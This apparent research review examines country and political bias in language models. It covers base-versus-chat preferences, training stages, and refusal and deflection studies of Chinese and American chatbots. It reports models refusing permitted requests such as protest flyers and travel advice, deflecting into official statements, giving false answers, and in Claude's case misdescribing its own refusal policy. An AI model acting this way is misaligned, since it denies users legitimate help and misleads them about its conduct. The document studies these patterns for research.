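The 79 stories cover 13 kinds of dispute, including border skirmishes, espionage and trade coercion. In the airspace story, country B shoots down an intruding aircraft from country A. Bladon and Bent filled the two places from a list of eight countries, which makes 28 pairs, seven of them with China. For France and China, the story gives four readings:

| A, the intruder | B, which shoots | Which country acted … | Answer that favours China |
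|---|---|---|---|
| France | China | more justifiably | B |
| China | France | more justifiably | A |
| France | China | less justifiably | A |
| China | France | less justifiably | B |

If a model always picks A, two of its answers favour China and two favour France, so the habit cancels out. The same is true if it always sides with the intruder. Each kind of story also has a version in which B is the aggressor.

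A story passed the consistency filter if the "more" and "less" questions gave opposite preferences in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of model and language. This left 31 stories. Raising the threshold to 90% leaves only 18 stories but makes the main results slightly stronger.

Only the chat models also got an opening sentence saying that both sides had valid perspectives, because the chat models might otherwise have refused to choose. When the researchers gave the sentence to both versions of Qwen and Mistral, or to neither, the difference between base and chat changed by at most about 0.3 log-odds.

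### What changed after post-training

The table shows each model's average preference for China in English, in log-odds. In the last column, the chat model wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing. (The base figures for Llama, Gemma and Mistral follow from the shifts that the paper reports.)

| Model | Base | Chat | Chat, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +0.84 |
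| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | −2.47 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.38 |
| Llama 3 | −0.2 to −0.3 | −0.96 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | −0.2 to −0.3 | −1.01 | −4.65 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.73 | −2.77 | −3.27 |

Qwen changed the most, by 3.06 log-odds, which is about a 21-fold shift in odds. The paper calls it an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 was the chat model's odds, and the base model started slightly below even odds.

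Six of the seven models, all except Yi, moved towards what Bladon and Bent count as the maker's side. The three Western models moved against China, and Qwen, Baichuan and GLM moved towards it.

"The maker's side" here means a bloc, since the Western models didn't simply favour their own countries. They disfavoured China least when its opponent was the United States, and Mistral's chat model scored its home country, France, at −1.46 in English. Among the Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. It favoured China far more strongly against Japan (+4.39) and the United States (+4.34) than against Indonesia (+0.78).

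A user might not notice Qwen's preference for China, which was visible only in the probabilities. When Qwen could explain itself before choosing, it picked China about as often as the other country. It tended to pick whichever country came second, writing that China's action seemed more justified in one version of a story and that Indonesia's did in the version with the countries swapped. Mistral and Gemma chose China in only about 25% and 29% of their written answers, so the strongest slants in the written answers were against China. These figures come from only 60 answers per model.

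### Invented countries, neutral instructions and other languages

Bladon and Bent used eight invented countries, four with names that suggest a language and four, such as Terluna, with names meant to suggest none. Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong at +0.88 and the English-sounding Bretherland at −1.03. A Chinese-sounding name was enough to produce a preference, but a smaller one than for the real China. The paper reports this test only for chat models, so it can't show at which stage of training the preference arose.

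Instructing Qwen to answer "as neutrally as possible" reduced its preference without removing it. On the question of who acted more justifiably, its score fell from +3.09 to +1.37, so 44% of the preference remained. On the opposite question, 64% remained. The paper's statement that more than half survives is true of the average, but not of the first question.

Mistral's score for France rose from −1.46 with English prompts to +0.45 with French ones. The paper describes this as the only case of a chat model favouring France, but its table lists positive scores in French for five others, including +0.57 for Gemma. Mistral's change was unusually large, but its size is uncertain because the model put only 9% of its probability on A or B in English, compared with 60% in French. The English score therefore describes only a small part of what the model might have said.

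Five of the seven chat models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, while Qwen and Baichuan were less favourable in Chinese. On average, the chat models' shift between the two languages was only 0.20 log-odds larger than that of their base models, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.66). For Chinese, the formal test therefore does not support the claim in the paper's title that the language of the prompt amplifies the bias.

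The base models' own shifts may be more informative. All seven were more favourable to China in Chinese, by 0.06 to 0.81 log-odds. If the direction of each shift were random, all seven would agree one time in 64. The pattern fits Waight and colleagues' argument that the Chinese training text is more favourable to China. The translations could also explain it, because the language model Claude wrote them in the style of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

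### How much seven pairs can show

If each model's direction of change were a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time, so the count is weak evidence that the bias follows the maker. Bladon and Bent also ran a test that accounts for the size of each shift, which gave p = 0.032.

That second result depends heavily on Mistral and GLM, which had the largest shifts apart from Qwen's and the least reliable base readings. Mistral's base model put 0.04% of its probability on A or B. GLM's base model was already strongly against China, and unlike the others it treated countries more equally after post-training. Bladon and Bent exclude GLM from their claim that base models are neutral, but include it in the count of six out of seven. Without Mistral and GLM, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.17.

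The table also gives only limited support to the claim that post-training *creates* the bias. Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Yi leaned slightly against China as base models and more strongly as chat models, so post-training may have amplified a small existing lean. GLM's lean shrank. Only Qwen and Baichuan changed direction, and Baichuan's final score isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, so the evidence that post-training creates bias comes mainly from Qwen.

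The study can't identify which part of post-training was responsible, because the companies don't publish enough about their methods. It also can't show whether anyone intended the result. Alibaba may have trained Qwen to take China's side, or the preference may be a side effect of training it to be helpful or to avoid offence. Larger models might also behave differently. Every story has to work for any two countries, so none deals with Taiwan, Xinjiang or Hong Kong, where a Chinese company would have the strongest reasons to intervene.

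### Why base models are hard to question

A neutral score can mean that a base model has no preference, or that the test failed to detect one. Bladon and Bent acknowledge this, but argue that their test can detect preferences in Qwen because it detected a strong one in the chat version. Qwen's base model also put 99.8% of its probability on A or B, so it followed the answer format.

That isn't conclusive, because a model can answer in the right format even when the question has little effect on its answer. Yahia and colleagues found this when they tested two smaller OLMo 2 models for social stereotypes. On a multiple-choice test, the models strongly favored particular answer letters, and their bias scores were close to zero. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of whole sentences, the same models gave higher probabilities to the stereotyped ones. Averaging over both answer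 orders, as Bladon and Bent did, removes the preference for a letter, but it can't reveal a preference about countries that didn't affect which letter the model chose.

In *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models and five base models. Most of the chat models came out left of centre, while the base models came out near the centre. However, the base models often didn't answer coherently, so he considered their results inconclusive.

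The wording of a prompt can determine whether a base model appears to lean left or right. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 89 political statements in 30 versions each and classified the free-text answers. Base models from the Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral families averaged close to zero, and their chat versions were further left. But the near-zero average of the smaller Llama 2 base model combined large leans in opposite directions. The model leaned moderately left when asked to "give your opinion" on a statement and strongly right when asked to "please respond" to it.

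One solution is to show the base model what an answer looks like. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, used a questionnaire that 192 members of the Swiss parliament had filled in as candidates. They gave each model one politician's yes-or-no answers to 60 questions and had it predict the answer to another. They measured bias as the difference between the share of "yes" answers the model predicted and the share the politicians gave.

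Without the 60 examples, "yes" and "no" were usually not among the base models' ten most likely next tokens. Adding the examples made Llama 3.1's scores usable and much less sensitive to rewording, but the first OLMo base model still answered "no" to every question.

Post-training had a small or moderate effect on most questions, but it reversed the bias on some. Before post-training, the larger Llama model overestimated by 21 percentage points the share of politicians who thought it best for a child if one parent stays at home. Afterwards, it underestimated that share by 26.5 points. Across all seven test questions, its average error hardly changed (9.2 points before and 9.4 after), and the model didn't move consistently left or right.

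This method gives clearer results, but it measures how accurately a model predicts a particular politician, because the 60 examples reveal that politician's views. A model could do this well and still take one side when a user asks for its own opinion.

### Domestic politics: two conflicting results

Ceron and colleagues found that, on domestic issues, Olmo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as its later versions. This result and Bladon and Bent's could both be right if models learn opinions about taxes and immigration in pretraining, and opinions about foreign states in post-training.

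Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, provide evidence against this explanation, finding that base models can look fairly neutral on domestic issues too. They gave questions from two large surveys of American voters to the base and chat versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and placed the models on the same scale as the voters. On the 2022 survey, strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and the chat models clustered around −2.75. The base models were mostly within a point of voters who lean towards neither party, although Llama was already at −1.73. The 2024 survey showed the same pattern.

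Some of this neutrality may come from averaging. The base models gave an almost even mix of liberal and conservative answers, which averages out to the centre just as consistently moderate answers would. The answers weren't just random, since more than 85% stayed the same when the researchers reversed the answer options. They excluded a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always picked the first option. After post-training, the models' answers were about as ideologically consistent as those of strong partisans. Post-training may therefore have made the models' opinions more coherent as well as moving them left.

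The two studies of domestic politics also measured different things. Aldahoul and colleagues measured how far a model is from the centre, while Ceron and colleagues looked mainly at whether its versions lean the same way. A base model with a weak left-wing lean would look nearly neutral in the first study and left-leaning in the second. Ceron and colleagues could also detect a weak lean more easily, because they collected 2,160 answers to each statement, using 72 wordings. Even so, Olmo 3's base model had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues.

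Another possible explanation is that some base models were trained on more than ordinary web text. Olmo 3's base model had also trained on example instructions and on text from other companies' models. Bladon and Bent set GLM aside because they suspected something similar. By that standard, Olmo 3's base model can't show the effect of pretraining on ordinary web text alone. Pythia is a cleaner case because its corpus is older than ChatGPT, and it showed no significant stance on four of the eight issues. But Pythia also gave many invalid answers, which could have hidden a stance. Falcon 2's base model mostly leaned the same way as Olmo 3's.

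Amplification fits the domestic results best. Olmo 3's base model had a weak lean that later grew, and Llama 3.1 already leaned toward the Democrats before post-training pushed it further. The growth in Olmo 3's lean is also consistent with its training data, because the fine-tuning examples take a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight issues.

Qwen is again the hardest model to explain this way. Studies by Bladon and Bent and by Aldahoul and colleagues both tested the same 7-billion-weight Qwen model and found its base version close to neutral. Post-training moved it towards China in disputes between states and towards strong Democrats on American issues. Alibaba probably didn't aim for the second result. The chat versions of Falcon and Llama ended up in almost the same position, so a more plausible cause is something the companies' post-training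 has in common, such as similar example answers. If the move towards the Democrats was a side effect, the move towards China could have been one too, although Alibaba would have had more reason to want it.

### Following a model through training

Comparing two versions of a model shows that something changed between them, but finding out when requires the checkpoints in between. Researchers disagree about which training stage matters most.

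Bhatia and colleagues, who didn't study pretraining, found that fine-tuning on example answers mattered most. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, preference training mattered most. The content of the preference pairs can explain the difference, since Olmo's pairs ranked an assistant's conduct, while the two answers in each of the popular pairs that Bhatia and colleagues used rarely differ in political stance.

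Ceron and colleagues compared Olmo 3's answers with its training data at each stage. The correlation was already 0.91 to 0.92 for the base model, then 0.96 after fine-tuning and 0.93 after preference training. They take this as a sign that pretraining establishes the match. But each correlation uses only eight issues, and the margins of error overlap widely, so it is unclear whether the match improved.

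The study of more than 780 checkpoints by Yahia and colleagues follows models from the start of pretraining, but it measures social stereotypes about gender, race, religion, age, disability and similar traits, not political slant. It compares the probabilities of paired sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". Nationality is one of the categories, but a stereotype about Italians is different from a bias toward Italy's side in a border dispute.

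These stereotypes appeared early in pretraining and then changed little. From early in training, models also tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence more strongly when its words appeared together more often in their own training text. The researchers accounted for differences in how common the words were.

This is nearly the opposite of what Bladon and Bent found for states, and both could be right. "Lazy" appearing near "Italy" is a simple pattern that a model can learn by predicting words. Deciding whether China was justified in shooting down an aircraft requires an overall judgment, and a base model may have many associations with China without combining them into a judgment. The different tests could also explain the disagreement. Comparing the probabilities of "China acted justifiably" and "France acted justifiably" at the end of each story could check this, because it would avoid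 answer letters.

### Tracing answers to documents and internal features

A preference that first appears during pretraining could come from any of billions of documents. Xu and colleagues narrowed the search by topic, using keywords to find, for example, 206 documents in OLMo's training corpus on the Supreme Court case about lethal injection. They found a correlation between such documents and the model's answers, but it doesn't identify which documents shaped an answer. A keyword search finds documents on the topic whether or not they influenced the model, and misses others that might have taught it a general attitude to punishment.

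A more direct test is to remove part of the training data and train the model again. Yahia and colleagues examined 25 small models that differed only in their pretraining data. Leaving out Reddit text moved the models' gender preferences closer to even on both of the study's main tests. On race, it raised the bias score on one test and lowered it on the other.

Chance also affects the results. Ten models trained on the same data, but with different random starting values, had similar overall scores but differed by up to 19 percentage points on stereotypes about physical appearance. A researcher who removed one newspaper from a corpus and retrained the model once could easily mistake such a difference for the newspaper's influence. Political slant may vary less, but researchers would have to train several models to find out.

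Yahia and colleagues also looked for stereotypes inside the models, using a method called activation patching. It takes three steps:

1. Run the model on a sentence and record its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the word for the group, such as a profession, which disrupts the stereotype.
3. Put back one of the recorded activations and measure how much of the stereotype returns.

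The researchers then put activations from a base model into its chat version, and vice versa. For OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, this restored the stereotypes about as well as the model's own activations did. The chat models therefore seem to represent these stereotypes internally in much the same way as their base models, and post-training seems to have changed only how strongly the models expressed them.

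The same method could help settle the dispute over Qwen's preference for China. If the base model's activations for "China" restored most of the preference in the chat model, the preference would probably depend on associations from pretraining that the forced-choice test did not detect. If only the chat model's own activations restored it, post-training must have changed how the model represents China. Post-training may instead have left the representation the same and changed how the model uses it, for instance by teaching it to take a side when it answers.

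## Refusals and the safety policies behind them

Post-training also teaches a model which requests to decline. These refusals can treat countries unequally even if the model has no preference between them. A chatbot that drafts leaflets against one president but not another gives the second president's opponents less help with their protests, whichever president it would rate higher if asked.

### From a written rule to a refusal

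A developer usually starts with a written rule, such as "don't help people break the law", and then has to turn it into training examples of requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer. The model generalises from these examples, so it can end up refusing more or fewer requests than the rule requires.

The developer or the hosting company can also put a filter around the model, such as a list of forbidden words or a classifier, to check the request, the answer or both. Outsiders sometimes see a filter at work. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen and found that some requests produced a "data inspection" error instead of an answer. Pan and Xu found that Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot responded to certain questions by suggesting a new topic and erasing the conversation.

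Some rules, such as China's, explicitly protect one state. But a rule that mentions no country can also have unequal effects. For example, mocking the king is a crime in Thailand but legal in Britain. If a model interprets "don't help people break the law" to include each country's local laws, it will write a rude limerick about Charles III but decline to write one about King Vajiralongkorn.

Filters and trained refusals can also block harmless requests. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

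A model can withhold information less obviously than by openly refusing. For example, it can deflect, which means answering a different question. When the Slovak think tank CEIAS asked the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 how Australia views the international order, Kimi wrote one sentence about Australia and then moved on to peaceful development under the leadership of the Communist Party (*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, 2026).

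A model can also shorten its answer by leaving out important information. One Chinese model described internet censorship as managing the internet "in accordance with the law" and didn't mention the Great Firewall. Or it can give a false answer. Another reply that Pan and Xu collected described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

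An open refusal at least alerts the user that something is missing, while a false answer doesn't. Researchers can't easily tell whether a policy caused a false answer, because models also invent facts about people they know little about.

### Questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models the same 145 questions, all requests for basic information. They took the subjects from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually.

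When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models (two versions of Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) refused between 0% and 2.8%. Some of the Chinese models also gave completely inaccurate answers more often. DeepSeek did so about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American models' range.

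Gaps in the Chinese training text could explain some of the Chinese models' refusals. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English. If Chinese text were the main cause, switching to English should have removed most of the refusals. The models refused somewhat less in English, but the difference between the languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o never refused, even in Chinese. The prompt language, whose effect Waight and colleagues attribute to state media, therefore changes how favourable GPT's answers are but hardly affects whether it answers.

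Second, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Mao Zedong, the charity law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, and the gap between the two groups narrowed. A model that was simply weaker or more cautious should have refused these questions too. According to their supplement, BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests, and rarely refused those about leaders or historical events.

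The second test is weaker than the first. Pan and Xu confirmed that a subject was less sensitive by checking that the Chinese search engine Baidu had information about it, so Chinese training text on these subjects is also plentiful. Their list of refusal phrases includes "I don't know" and "I do not have", so a model that lacked the information would count as refusing. The English questions help distinguish refusal from ignorance because there is plenty of English text about Chinese dissidents, though a Chinese company may have filtered that text too.

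Answer length adds little. Excluding refusals, answers averaged about 250 characters for Ernie Bot and about 515 for GPT-3.5, but ChatGLM's answers (447) were longer than GPT-4's (about 385). Some of the difference is probably stylistic.

ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, is also the only one whose tested version predates China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. This timing would fit the rules having caused the refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins may have made it more open. Pan and Xu say that their study doesn't establish that regulation was the cause.

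Seven of the nine models date from 2023, and even DeepSeek and GPT-4o, which the researchers tested in 2025, now have much stronger successors. Newer American models can also refuse often. *Model Audit*, on the companion site to the study by Waight and colleagues, gives a refusal rate of 23.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its questions call for judgements about leaders and institutions rather than basic facts, so the figures aren't comparable with Pan and Xu's, but they do show that a high refusal rate alone is weak evidence of where a model comes from.

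### The same request in another country

Liu and colleagues dealt with this problem by changing the country in the request. In a typical request, "an ordinary citizen" wants help organising a peaceful, lawful strike in Guangzhou and Wuhan against the Chinese government's new minimum-wage policy. Another version moves the strike to Lyon and Marseille and makes the government French. A third uses the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale.

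The researchers also varied whether the citizen supports or opposes the policy, and whether the citizen wants to organise other people or to research and write something alone. Across 18 policies, the combinations make 216 political requests. The researchers sent these to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two small open models. The table shows how often the larger models refused when the requests were in English.

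| Request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| set in invented towns | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| organising other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| researching or writing alone | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The Chinese models refused 62 percentage points more often when the request was about China than when it was about a foreign democracy. The requests differed only in the place names and the government, so general caution can't explain the gap. Kimi, for example, offered a practical framework for a petition in Canada but directed the organiser of the same petition in China to official channels.

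Requests to organise others raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 27 points, compared with 15 points for requests that opposed the government. The models refused 53.7% of requests even from citizens who wanted to organise *in support of* the government. Liu and colleagues connect this to earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but remove posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective than those censors, because they also refused 41.7% of requests to write something critical without organising others.

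The averages combine companies whose refusal patterns differ too much to come from a single Chinese policy. Doubao refused 61% of the requests about foreign democracies, so it was cautious about political activism almost everywhere. DeepSeek refused 11% of those requests and 90% of the ones about China, but it refused just as often whether or not the user wanted to organise others.

The models didn't simply mistake criticism for organising. In a separate test in Chinese, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi only had to label each request, and they correctly labelled 95.2% of the solitary requests as not mobilising anyone. Doubao refused even to label most requests about organising in China, though it labelled those about organising in other countries and about non-political events such as tree planting. This suggests that something in Doubao's service reacts to the subject, whatever the task.

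Liu and colleagues think the refusals protect China in particular, but every foreign country in the experiment is a democracy. The models might refuse just as often if the strike were in Russia or Saudi Arabia. A version set in another authoritarian state would separate the two explanations.

The American models also treated China differently. They refused almost no requests about other places, but the paper's figures imply that they refused roughly two thirds of requests to organise against the Chinese government and about a quarter of requests to organise in its support. They almost never refused to help someone who was writing on their own. Perhaps they had learned that organising a protest in China is dangerous. The paper reports the American models' results only as a group, so one or two of the four could account for most of these refusals.

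A broader comparison by Liu and colleagues was inconclusive. They matched 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging elections or staging a coup, with 58 harmful non-political requests of similar severity. The American models refused 94.3% of the non-political requests and 64.7% of the political ones, while the Chinese models refused 100% and 88.8%. The gap between the two groups was therefore 18.4 percentage points larger on political requests.

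To test whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers reassigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" to the eight models in all 70 possible ways. About a quarter of the assignments gave a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). Removing GPT-4o and Gemini, which refused the fewest political requests, changed the difference to −0.9 points. The study therefore doesn't show that Chinese models as a group are unusually strict about politics in general. The evidence for a political rule comes from comparing responses to the same request when it is set in China and when it is set elsewhere.

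### When refusals turn into official statements

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising stayed about the same, but the gap between China and foreign democracies fell from 62 points to 18. This was partly because the Chinese models deflected more. In Chinese, 23% of their political answers hedged heavily or steered the user elsewhere without openly declining, compared with 2% in English. If these count as refusals, the gap rises to 32 points. Counting only open refusals therefore understates how much the models restrict in Chinese.

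CEIAS studied deflection on a larger scale, with 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and about Taiwan separately. The topics ranged from national cuisine to political opposition. In English, 551 of 5,760 answers (about 10%) spent much of their length on China or the Party's positions, and about two thirds of those hardly mentioned the country the question was about. When asked about political opposition, Kimi K2.5 did this for 69% of the countries and DeepSeek V3.2 for 19%.

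Refusals varied by topic, but not visibly by a country's relations with China. Training or filters that react to words like "human rights" would produce this pattern, because the same words appear in questions about Beijing and about Estonia. On the ten most affected topics, the average refusal rate rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin.

This could be consistent with the finding that Chinese models help far more with activism abroad. A model may help organise a petition in Toronto and still answer with a slogan when asked how Canada treats its opposition. If models deflect questions in Mandarin regardless of which country they are about, that could also be why Liu and colleagues found a smaller gap in Chinese.

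The CEIAS figures are less reliable than those from Liu and colleagues' experiment. One researcher ran each question once, and Claude scored the answers. The questions also went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. The model that CEIAS calls DeepSeek could therefore behave differently elsewhere.

### Unequal criticism of leaders

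*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (Oversight Board, 2026) found that Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against Xi Jinping. Two news articles reported this finding, and both relied on this one study. They are *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026), published by the Associated Press in July 2026, and *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026), published by *Fortune* in August. The *Fortune* article also covered the work of Waight and colleagues. The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. One of the ten models the Board tested is Meta's.

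In March 2026, the Board asked the models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about ten governments. Five of the governments enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and the other five don't (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). Each request named a leader, an office, an institution or the government as a whole, and the Board repeated it five times. All the requests were in English and came from Australia, where such flyers are legal.

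On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive governments and 14% of those about the permissive ones. They differed widely:

| Model | Refused, permissive governments | Refused, restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
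| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

(The report contradicts itself in places. A separate table on Taiwan has Gemini 3 Flash refusing some requests, for instance.)

So not all American models criticise democratic leaders more readily, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick do. Claude wrote all five flyers each against Trump and King Charles, but none against Xi, the Saudi crown prince or the Thai king. Its explanations were also unreliable. It refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, saying it made no such material about any political figure, "regardless of country".

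A model that refuses to write against a leader does not necessarily favour him. When the Board asked whether people should support each government, the models that answered were less likely to answer yes for restrictive governments. Llama refused all five requests for flyers against Xi, but whenever it gave an opinion on supporting the authorities in a restrictive country, it answered no. Llama would therefore look sympathetic to Beijing in a test that counted only refusals, but hostile in a test of opinions.

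The Board couldn't determine the cause, but its results count against some simpler explanations, including legal caution. The companies tell their users to obey local laws, and Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about the Thai and Cambodian kings almost always mentioned criminal penalties or laws against insulting the monarch. But Gemini and Llama both wrote all five flyers against Erdogan, although Turkey enforces such laws. Claude Opus 4.1 also refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan, which has no such restrictions, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive governments. The overall refusal rate for Taiwan was the fifth highest of the ten, above that of at least one restrictive country. A rule about local law would not produce these results, though a learned habit of treating anything connected with China as delicate might explain the Taiwan refusals.

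Safety training fits more of the evidence. Nearly all the models that refused any requests refused to write flyers more often than limericks, and a flyer is more likely to bring people into the street. When models advised against protesting in a restrictive country, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries. The American models in the experiment by Liu and colleagues behaved similarly, declining to help organise protests in China but helping with criticism by individuals acting alone. A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't good evidence by itself, but here the refusals follow the same pattern. However, the caution is misplaced if the person asking is somewhere like Brisbane, where protesting is less risky.

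Training text probably contributes too. A model could learn from news reports of trials that criticising the Thai king can lead to prison, and so associate the subject with crime. But training text doesn't easily explain why Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests about restrictive governments while Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Google presumably trained both on similar text, so the difference more likely arose in post-training. Testing the base models would help, but Google doesn't release them.

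The Board also turned off the cloud companies' optional safety filters, and it ran the DeepSeek models on Google's cloud service, mainly on servers in the United States. The refusals therefore probably came from the models' weights rather than from a filter that a Chinese company applied to its own service. All 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave about the Chinese authorities were favourable to them. Products built on these models are likely to produce similar refusals and favourable opinions.

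### What official rules prove

A written rule can show what a government or company wanted, which no test of a model's answers can do. The clearest case is China's 2023 rules, which, as Pan and Xu describe them, require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites separatism or undermines national unity. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before releasing them, and the regulator can punish violations.

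A technical standard sets out how to test whether models meet these aims. According to CEIAS, a company must submit 2,000 test questions, and its model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, either by refusing or by staying within official limits. The model may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. The current version of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025.

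These numbers give companies a reason to prefer deflection. A model that refused every question containing a sensitive word could fail for refusing too much, but one that recited the official position would be safe. This may be why some newer Chinese models produce so many official statements. But the standard can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 come from companies under the same rules and deflected much less in English than Kimi and DeepSeek did.

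The rules also cover training data. An earlier version of the standard, which AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* reproduces in translation, sets requirements for both the training text and the model. In a 2025 report that Pan and Xu quote, the Chinese regulator praised BaiChuan's developer for dropping questionable data sources, and two other companies for blocking politically sensitive content more accurately. The report is better evidence than the rules alone because it describes changes that companies made. Since the same regulation shapes both training data and refusal policy in Chinese models, researchers can't treat the two as fully separate causes of bias.

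Chinese law doesn't require all the refusals found in the tests. In Sidley's translation, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) exempt services that companies don't offer to the public in China. These rules don't require a copy of DeepSeek on an American server to refuse an Australian user's question. Such refusals most likely occur because it is convenient for a company to train one model for every market, and that model has the same restrictions everywhere.

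The United States has no comparable rule for models in general. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. It calls for truthfulness and "ideological neutrality", and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it is meant to keep out. Developers of these models may not deliberately build partisan judgements into answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In guidance of December 2025, the budget office told agencies to write these principles into contracts and to ask sellers for documents such as usage policies and summaries of how a model works.

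The order shows that the government wanted to move models away from one side of American politics, but it doesn't establish that any model changed. Testing that would require comparing versions from before and after the order, and even then other changes in training could account for any difference. The order also can't explain the leftward lean that researchers measured before July 2025. Its examples concern race and gender, and it doesn't address criticism of foreign leaders.

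Company policies are a different kind of evidence because the companies use them in training. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI asked for an objective point of view by default and no agenda of the model's own. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for balanced information on political questions and discourages unsolicited opinions. Neither document gives Xi or the Thai king special protection.

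GPT-5.2 refused at nearly equal rates, 23% and 24%, which is consistent with an even-handed policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals were not consistent with one, even though Anthropic's original constitution explicitly cited human rights, as the Oversight Board points out. This is compatible with Anthropic's 94% score for even-handedness, which Osmonbekov mentions, because a model can treat both American parties alike and still refuse to criticise a foreign ruler.

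Claude's refusals therefore look like a side effect of safety training. Examples that taught it to avoid putting people in danger could have made it more likely to refuse requests involving dissent in dangerous places, without anyone at Anthropic deciding to protect Xi from criticism. The training examples would be much better evidence than the published principles, since they would show whether anyone had labelled a request for a flyer against Xi as one to refuse.

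## Experiments that change only the prompt

People outside Anthropic can't read the training examples behind Claude's refusal to write a flyer against Xi, but they can change the request and compare the answers. Because the model's weights stay the same between requests, any difference must come from the prompt or from the randomness in how any chatbot generates answers.

When changing only the prompt changes a model's slant, the prompt may have supplied the slant, as when an operator tells a chatbot to take China's side, or it may have brought out a slant that training put there. If a model answers the same neutral question by assigning Crimea to Russia in Russian and to Ukraine in Ukrainian, it must have learned something different about Crimea in the two languages. The experiment can't show whether it did so in pretraining or in post-training.

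Researchers can separate a maker effect from a prompt-language effect by varying one at a time. Comparing DeepSeek in Chinese with GPT in English changes both at once. (Any comparison of makers also changes the weights, so it shows that the models disagree but not why.)

### Makers and languages

In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI's Grok and an OpenAI model (which the paper calls both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) rate six leaders from 1, very unfavourable, to 5, very favourable. When prompted in English, all four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy favourably, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump unfavourably. The three Western models also rated Xi Jinping unfavourably, but DeepSeek did not.

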